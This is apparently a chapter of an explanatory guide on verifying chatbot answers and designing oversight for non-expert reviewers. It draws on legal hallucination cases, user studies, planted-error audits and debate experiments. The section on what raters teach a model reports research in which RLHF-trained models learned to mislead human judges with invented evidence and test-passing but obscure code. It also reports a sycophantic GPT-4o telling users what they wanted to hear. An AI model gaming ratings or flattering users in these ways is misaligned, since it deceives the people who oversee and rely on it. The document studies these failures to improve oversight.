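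Stopping at the third step can make a false claim more believable. A student checking Illingworth's invented 27% might have been reassured because the paper itself is real.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known failure to check an AI answer came in Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Mata said a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the time limit for such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the limit.

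According to *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling on the lawyers' conduct, Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine". He told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, then asked for supporting cases, which ChatGPT made up. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, read the document for flow and large grammatical errors and signed it without looking at any of the cases.

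Schwartz looked up the most important case ChatGPT gave him, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, although in a common version of the story he only asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. He couldn't find *Varghese* but relied on it anyway. "Maybe it's unpublished," he recalled thinking, or maybe it was hard to get access to. He had also found two of ChatGPT's other cases in his firm's research service, which may have made the missing one seem less worrying.

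He did ask ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available in two legal databases. But he gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. He first implied that the reply had reassured him before he submitted the cases. Later he said he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer was false. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, so the episode involved concealment as well as misplaced trust.

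Each step of the procedure would have exposed a problem or pointed towards one:

| Step | What it would have shown in *Mata* |
|---|---|
| Pick the claims that matter | The argument depended on courts having ruled that bankruptcy pauses the time limit |
| Find the original | The reference for *Varghese* led to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar* |
| Check that it exists | The appeals court had no such decision, and no party named Varghese since at least 2010 |
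| Check that it says this | Avianca's lawyers found a few of the cited cases, but these did not support the points |
| Look for disagreement | ChatGPT said the answer depended on national law, while courts have generally held that the treaty aims for uniform time limits |

Schwartz's excuse for the missing case would be reasonable if he had been searching an incomplete database. As a made-up example, suppose that 10% of a chatbot's references are invented and that a database never contains an invented case. A reference that doesn't turn up has about an 85% chance of being invented if the database holds 98% of real cases, but only about an 18% chance if it holds half of them. *Varghese* was supposedly a published decision of a federal appeals court, which a good database should contain. When a search fails, the next step is to try a more complete collection, and to leave the claim out if it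 still can't be found.

The text of *Varghese* that the lawyers later gave the court also had flaws that a careful reader could have noticed without a database. Castel calls its legal analysis "gibberish", the person bringing the claim changes partway through, and the decision stops without a conclusion. But ChatGPT wrote that text in early 2023, and current models are much less likely to mix up who is suing whom.

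### Real cases, wrong claims

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about invented citations and other false AI content in legal cases. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

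Charlotin logged 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that the total isn't very high "all things considered". But a case enters the database only when someone notices the error and a court writes about it. It is easy to prove that a cited case was invented, because nobody can produce it. A wrong description of a real case is easier to miss, so the decline could partly reflect errors that are harder to notice.

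There are signs of a shift from fabricated cases to misquoted or misrepresented ones. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that a federal appeals court said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations. Charlotin records fabricated and misrepresented cases separately, and an entry from a British tribunal in November 2025 lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones.

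Free tools can handle the third step. Hicks describes one from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that compares references with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. She says it doesn't check whether a case supports the point, which still takes a careful reading. A quick skim may miss the error, according to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, because a wrongly cited case often comes from a related area of law.

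A corrected brief can still misdescribe the cases it cites. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The lawyers who had written it admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. They had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases unchanged. Under a recent US court rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), filers must verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

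Claims from specialist AI tools also need to be looked up elsewhere. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research systems that retrieve documents before they write. Those systems have probably improved since, but they can still retrieve a real case and describe it inaccurately.

### When searching makes things worse

Looking a claim up can also mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on people who searched online to judge news stories. In one, 3,006 people rated recently published stories. Those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. The other four experiments gave consistent results.

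The quality of the search results seems to matter a great deal, since Aslett and colleagues found the effect mainly among people whose search engines returned lower-quality information. Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, but the evidence that it did so for true stories from mainstream sources was inconsistent. Part of the effect may therefore be a general shift towards belief, which is harmful when the story is false.

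*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite. In that study, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and they also rated the speakers as less credible. The results may differ because reliable information about COVID-19 was probably easy to find, whereas good sources may not yet have covered a false story from the past few days. The studies also differed in other ways.

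An AI answer about an established fact, such as the usual dose of a common medicine, should be closer to the second situation. The risk is greater for recent events and obscure subjects, where a chatbot may also be least reliable. The historian who searched for "minimum wage.com" had a similar problem, because her search terms favoured the site's own pages. Someone who pastes a chatbot's sentence into a search engine may likewise find mainly pages that repeat the claim.

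A reader who leaves a chatbot to check its answer may first read another model's answer, in the AI summary above the search results. A November 2026 blog post, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), quoted a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who had cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. An AI summary is another set of claims to check, though the prosecutor may have thought of reading it as looking something up. The reader completes the second step of the procedure only by opening the source itself.

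### Asking a second AI

Putting the same question to another chatbot is quick but may not be an independent check, because different models learn from much of the same text and can repeat the same error. Magnus includes comparing several sources among his five ways to judge a claim, but doubts that it works well for chatbots.

How much a second answer is worth depends on how often the two systems make the same mistake. Suppose that two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. In the first column below, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer half the time. In the second, they give the same wrong answer to 80 questions, and each makes 20 errors that the other doesn't. (These numbers are invented.)

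| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the models agree | 815 | 960 |
| Share of those agreed answers that are wrong | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Questions on which they disagree | 185 | 40 |
| First model's errors that disagreement exposes | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Agreement between two AI models is excellent evidence that an answer is right if their errors are independent. If they mostly share errors, agreement lowers the chance of a mistake only from 10% to 8.3%. Disagreement is useful in both cases, because when the models disagree, the first is wrong about half the time. A second AI is therefore more useful for finding claims that need looking up than for approving the rest.

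Two models are unlikely to make the same wrong guess about an isolated fact, such as Kalai's birthday, for which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. They are much more likely to repeat the same mistake if it appears on many web pages, particularly if both search the web and find the same pages.

Yazan and colleagues found some evidence that consulting a second AI helps. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button for a Google search, or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. People who consulted more AI sources, including search summaries, gave more correct answers, but those who opened more ordinary web pages did not.

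The details weaken the case for asking a second AI. Using other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was right. When it was wrong, and people most needed help, the association was small and not statistically significant. Checking with a second AI may have reassured people who doubted correct answers without doing much to help them spot wrong ones.

Yazan and colleagues also compared each person's accuracy across questions. People who generally used other AI sources were more accurate than people who didn't, but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they used more of them than usual. This suggests that people who consult several AI systems are better at such questions for some other reason, or that the benefit doesn't depend on how many they consult. The researchers recommend consulting other AI tools as a possible strategy. An experiment that randomly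 assigned people to use a second AI would give better evidence of whether it helps.

The questions were also unusually hard to look up. Chatbots could now answer most of the questions that had once defeated them, so the researchers wrote five of the six themselves, choosing subjects on which web sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer is Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia. Someone who stopped at the first page that matched the chatbot's answer would have thought it was confirmed. Yazan and colleagues think this happened often, because participants had seen the chatbot's answer first and treated one matching source as enough. The poor result for web pages therefore doesn't mean that looking things up is useless for ordinary questions, but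 it does show why the last step is to look for sources that disagree.

### Who checks at all

Checking seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In the same experiment, 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots less in general were more likely to look elsewhere. People were also more likely to open ordinary pages if they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

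There was no detectable difference in how often participants checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers, even though many said they went by intuition, for example by checking when an answer sounded wrong. This is what one would expect if right and wrong answers read alike. The participants may not be typical, because many other people dropped out when they learned that they had to install the browser extension.

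Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which participants answered medical questions and could search the web. Those who also had access to AI looked things up less often than those without it, and gave less accurate answers.

Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a warm version of the chatbot, which rewrote the same answers with emojis and emotional language, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to continue. The warm tone did not change how often people checked the answers, but the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot.

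Yazan and colleagues stress that this effect was significant only for wrong answers. But the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more inclined to agree in general, not worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly. The result is worth taking seriously, but it is one finding among many tests in a fairly small study.

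A larger experiment by Liao and Sundar supports this. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes how 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question and received false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar think a conversational style makes people less likely to assume that a machine lacks human intuition and judgement.

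The researchers also tested ways to encourage checking. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before they could continue, some could click one if they wanted to, and the rest had neither. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked the button. Trust fell only among those who clicked, so the warning icon alone was not enough to lower it.

When clicking was optional, the people who clicked may already have been more suspicious, so we can't attribute all of their lower trust to the button. Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether the button helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. A built-in button also differs from lateral reading because the company that runs the chatbot decides what counts as evidence.

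The evidence that looking up AI answers helps is mostly indirect. The civics course taught students to leave a page and search, but it used material written by people. Yazan and colleagues studied AI answers but didn't teach anyone how to check them. To test this directly, researchers would teach the claim-by-claim procedure to one group and not to another, give both groups right and wrong answers from a current model, and record both what they looked up and what they finally believed.

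## Designing oversight for people who are not experts

Many people have to approve AI answers in fields they don't know well. A patient decides whether to follow a chatbot's medical advice, and an office worker approves a contract summary they could not have written. Such a person is a *non-expert overseer*, someone who must accept, reject or correct AI output but can't judge it by reading it. Their review is useful only if it catches errors that would otherwise get through.

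Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people use strong models for medical decisions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, and 1,298 people in the UK each worked through one or two of them. For each scenario, they chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

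Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who had a model's help named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

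Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations, and people then often left it out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

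These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But developers can't assume that a better model will solve the problem, and they can't test for the problem without real users. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did.

Good oversight uses what people know and can check. The experiment also suggests that people without medical training can contribute, because they know their own symptoms. One participant seems to have deliberately held back a detail and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Similarly, a traveller knows the budget for a trip, and almost anyone can open a source and look for the relevant sentence.

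### What design measures achieve and what they cost

The simplest measure is a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial they cover, by Kıyak and colleagues, this warning did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another, by Bo and colleagues, 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from pictures. A permanent disclaimer and two other measures each reduced *overreliance* (accepting an AI system's wrong answers) in at least some versions of the test. But they generally did not help people rely on the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

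A warning is easy to display, but it may do little to protect the organisation that displays it. Blanchard and colleagues point to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. They also note that the same organisation may advertise its system as reliable, which undermines the warning.

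Explanations and sources are more specific to each answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people eight answers each from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. (They don't.)

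The table shows how often participants gave the right answer. The last column applies these results to a system that is wrong 5% of the time, assuming people would treat its answers the same way.

| What came with the answer | System right | System wrong | Overall, if half the answers are wrong | Overall, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 45% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 48% | 75% |
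| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 53% | 71% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 52% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree with the system more often whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less curious. When a correct answer had no sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%. Sources were more useful because they made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

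The best choice depends on how often the system is wrong. Sources alone gave the best overall result in the experiment, but adding an explanation does better when fewer than about 43% of the answers are wrong. Explanations persuade people to accept answers, which helps when most of the answers are right. But people also accept more of the wrong ones, so a designer who worries about a few dangerous mistakes might still prefer sources alone.

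For answers without an explanation, adding sources made participants spend about 30 seconds longer on wrong answers and 11 seconds longer on right ones. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When people opened one for a wrong answer, they answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but in ordinary use, links can raise trust without supporting the claim.

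Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. That could help because so many people overlook them, but it would not flag wrong answers that are consistent.

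Questioning the chatbot further may not help much. In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their final answer in only three of 47 tasks, though all three changes were from wrong to right.

Highlighting can also direct people to the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those with the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those with the search engine, and the two groups were similarly accurate on the first four pairs. For the last pair, the AI tool tended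 to give the wrong cargo space for one car, and only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users.

In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool. For some of them, the tool marked a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the question with the error, 26% of people chose correctly without any marks, 53% with red marks, and 58% when the tool also marked the other numbers in green. People who saw the marks also searched more and took longer, mostly when the answer was doubtful.

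The test conditions favoured highlighting, however. The researchers set up the question so that the model's wrong number would tend to have a low probability. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every search after the first, so people who asked again got accurate figures. A real system might repeat its mistake. It might also give a wrong number a high probability and mark it green.

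Another approach is to slow people down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right three quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to ask for it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

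When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time if they first had to ask for it, make their own choice or wait. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time. Slowing people down therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy they lost when the AI was wrong.

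Across all the meals, whether the suggestion was right or wrong, slowing people down made almost no difference (57% against 56%). Because people did better on the wrong suggestions but not overall, this implies they did slightly worse on the right ones. They also found these versions of the system more complex. Even so, asking people to decide first may be worthwhile when errors are serious, because seeing advice before thinking about a question makes people less willing to admit that they don't know.

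A warning could be more useful if it described where the system tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this on 225 people, who were asked to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked without AI, some had a simulated AI, and some had the simulated AI plus a note whenever an item belonged to a group that the AI often got wrong, such as two similar species of woodpecker.

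Blanchard and colleagues call such descriptions promising and report that they improved error checking and reliance in all three tasks. The original study's results are weaker. People who had the AI with descriptions were more accurate overall than people with no AI in two of the tasks, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without descriptions in any task. The descriptions significantly improved accuracy on only one of the six groups of difficult items, the woodpeckers.

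The hotel reviews show that knowing where a system fails may not be enough. The AI was right about only three of the ten reviews that had notes, so someone who reversed its verdict every time would have been right about seven. Yet the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. Such notes take a lot of work, because someone has to test the system to find its weak points and test it again when developers update it.

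### Choosing which answers to check

A reviewer who can't check everything also has to decide where to look. Suppose that a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and that a reviewer has time to check 300 and catches 80% of the errors among them. (These numbers are invented.) Then

errors caught = errors among the answers checked × catch rate.

If the reviewer chooses 300 answers at random, those answers will contain about 15 of the 50 errors. The reviewer catches 12, and 38 get through. If the reviewer can choose 300 answers that contain 35 of the errors, the reviewer catches 28, and 22 get through.

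Choosing which items to check matters more here than catching every error in them. A reviewer who caught every error in 300 randomly chosen items would find only 15, while one who caught just half the errors in the well-chosen 300 would find 17 or 18.

The signs used to choose which answers to review don't have to be very accurate. The chosen 300 contain 70% of the wrong answers and about 28% of the right ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Tone is unlikely to separate them that well if right and wrong answers sound alike. Better candidates are the model's own probability for its answer, disagreement between two systems, and the kind of question, such as an obscure fact or a rule that changed recently. Reviewers should also consider how much harm a mistake could do, and check a doubtful dose before a doubtful film title even if the title is more likely to be wrong.

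The 700 unchecked answers still contain 15 errors, so labelling the whole batch "reviewed" would be misleading. The signs may also stop working when developers change the model. To detect this, the reviewer could use 30 of the 300 checks on answers chosen at random from the rest. In this example, that would reduce the errors caught from 28 to about 26, but over many batches it would show how many errors the selection was missing.

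### Measuring what a reviewer misses

The 80% catch rate in the example is an assumption. A reviewer's real rate is hard to know because an organisation can count the errors the reviewer reports, but not the ones nobody noticed. It can estimate the rate by planting errors. Someone takes answers that experts have confirmed, puts errors into some of them, keeps a list of the changes and mixes the answers into the reviewer's normal work. They then count how many planted errors the reviewer catches and remove any that were missed before anyone uses the answers.

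Suppose the organisation plants 40 errors and the reviewer catches 24, a catch rate of 60%. If the reviewer also reports 18 real errors in the answers they checked, those answers probably contained about 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30, so the reviewer probably missed about 12. The estimate is rough, because with only 40 planted errors the true catch rate could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. The organisation should also count how many correct answers the reviewer rejects.

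How often people catch one kind of error may not predict how often they catch another. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, planted errors in AI advice on everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. In a pilot, 21 people each saw one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six people noticed the broken requirement, and one noticed the factual error. Testing reviewers only on broken requirements would therefore greatly overestimate how often they catch factual errors. Most people also missed the broken requirement, which they could have found by comparing the answer with their instructions.

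Planted errors can also reveal problems that users don't report. In the main experiment, the assistant asked half of the 180 participants two questions about their preferences before it answered. These people felt that it understood them better and were more satisfied, so a company that asked only about satisfaction would have seen only an improvement. But they also spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the answer that the questions had covered.

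### What raters teach a model

Oversight by non-experts also shapes models, because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters approve 90% of right answers, 60% of wrong answers with a polished argument and 30% of wrong answers with a clumsy one. A model that can't find the right answer can still double its approval rate by polishing its argument. Training on these ratings would then teach the model to argue persuasively as well as to answer correctly.

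In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a second model to predict human ratings and then training the first to score well on those predictions. For the programs, the researchers used two simple tests in place of ratings. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, allowing three minutes for a story question and ten for a program.

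Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, it rose by 18.3 points. The training had removed some of the signs the judges relied on. The story model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried, and it made fewer of the common mistakes they looked for.

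Later work casts doubt on the size of this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model did not have enough text to answer the question. The model that gave the rewards was not given the story. Correct answers were therefore seldom possible and not reliably rewarded, which left persuasion as the main way to improve. When the researchers supplied the missing text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

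The researchers who reran the experiment covered only one of its three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human judges. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was a realistic part of the design. This is a fair point about the judge, since a rater who hasn't read the story is in much the same position as a non-expert overseer, but it is less convincing about the model, which in practice often has the information it needs. The original experiment shows how raters could teach a model to mislead them, but it is a poor guide to how much this happens in commercial systems.

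The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related problem in a commercial model, GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic after an update in April 2025. It told users what they wanted to hear, and even took seriously a user's claim to be God. Chandna and colleagues attribute such cases to training on feedback from users rather than from paid raters. Users may reward an answer because it pleases them, while a rater with no access to the facts may reward it because it sounds convincing. Giving raters sources and enough time to read them should help with answers that only sound convincing, but not necessarily with answers that please users.

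### Hearing two systems argue

A person who can't judge one AI's answer might do better after hearing two AIs argue for opposite answers. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a single disputed point may be easier to judge than the whole question. Researchers have tested this mostly with questions about long stories, with mixed results.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found no benefit from debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), where people rather than AI systems wrote the arguments. Adding a round of replies in a second experiment didn't help either. But Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which people who had read a story debated in front of judges who hadn't. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from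 a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered questions about a story correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without any arguments. However, the debaters could quote from the story, and software showed the judges which quotations were genuine, so the judges received evidence as well as arguments, which may account for much of the gain.

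*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, supports this explanation, although its judges were weaker AI models, not people. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. On other tasks, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judges answer alone.

Debate seems most useful when it gives the judge evidence to check. It takes longer to follow than a single answer, and it may fail if both systems make the same mistake. The debaters in these experiments were much weaker than current models, so it is unclear how well people would judge debates between more persuasive ones.

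### When the system is better than its overseer

Oversight becomes harder when the AI is more often right than the person checking it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The researchers had first marked several correct answers wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

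When an answer key and a strong model disagree, either may be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the key is wrong on 4% of problems and the model on 2%, that their errors are independent, and that they never give the same wrong answer. Of 10,000 problems, the key alone will be wrong on 392 and the model alone on 192. The key is therefore wrong in about two thirds of the cases where only one of them is. A reviewer who rejected every answer that differed from the key would reject more right answers than wrong ones. Training on such a key would also penalise the model for some correct answers.

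When a human and an AI give different solutions to a calculation, non-experts can't redo it to find out which is right, as a specialist could. A confident human solution is also no easier for them to judge than a confident AI one. But they can treat the disagreement as a reason to have both solutions checked, instead of assuming that the human one is right.

In mathematics, it is sometimes possible to check an answer without relying on anyone's impression of it. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). At 17 million lines, the proof was far too long for anyone to judge by reading, but it was written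 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

A Lean proof begins with definitions and a few basic assumptions. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, so persuasive wording has no effect. A single invalid step makes the proof fail. People still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. That requires expertise, but far less work than following 17 million lines.

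This kind of check is much stronger than the tests in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, because a formal proof has to establish the statement for every case it covers. A program can pass a few simple tests and still fail on other inputs, so a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

Few everyday claims can be checked by logic alone, because most also depend on facts about the world. Suppose a chatbot recommends 200 milligrams of a medicine for a child who weighs 20 kilograms, based on a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram. A computer can confirm the multiplication, but it can't derive the right dose per kilogram from axioms. That figure comes from clinical trials, and it may not suit a child with another illness.

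Software can check parts of an everyday answer. It can confirm a sum, search a source for the exact words of a quotation, or compare a hotel's price with the user's budget. The user can then spend their time on questions software can't settle as reliably, such as whether the source supports the claim and whether the advice fits their situation.
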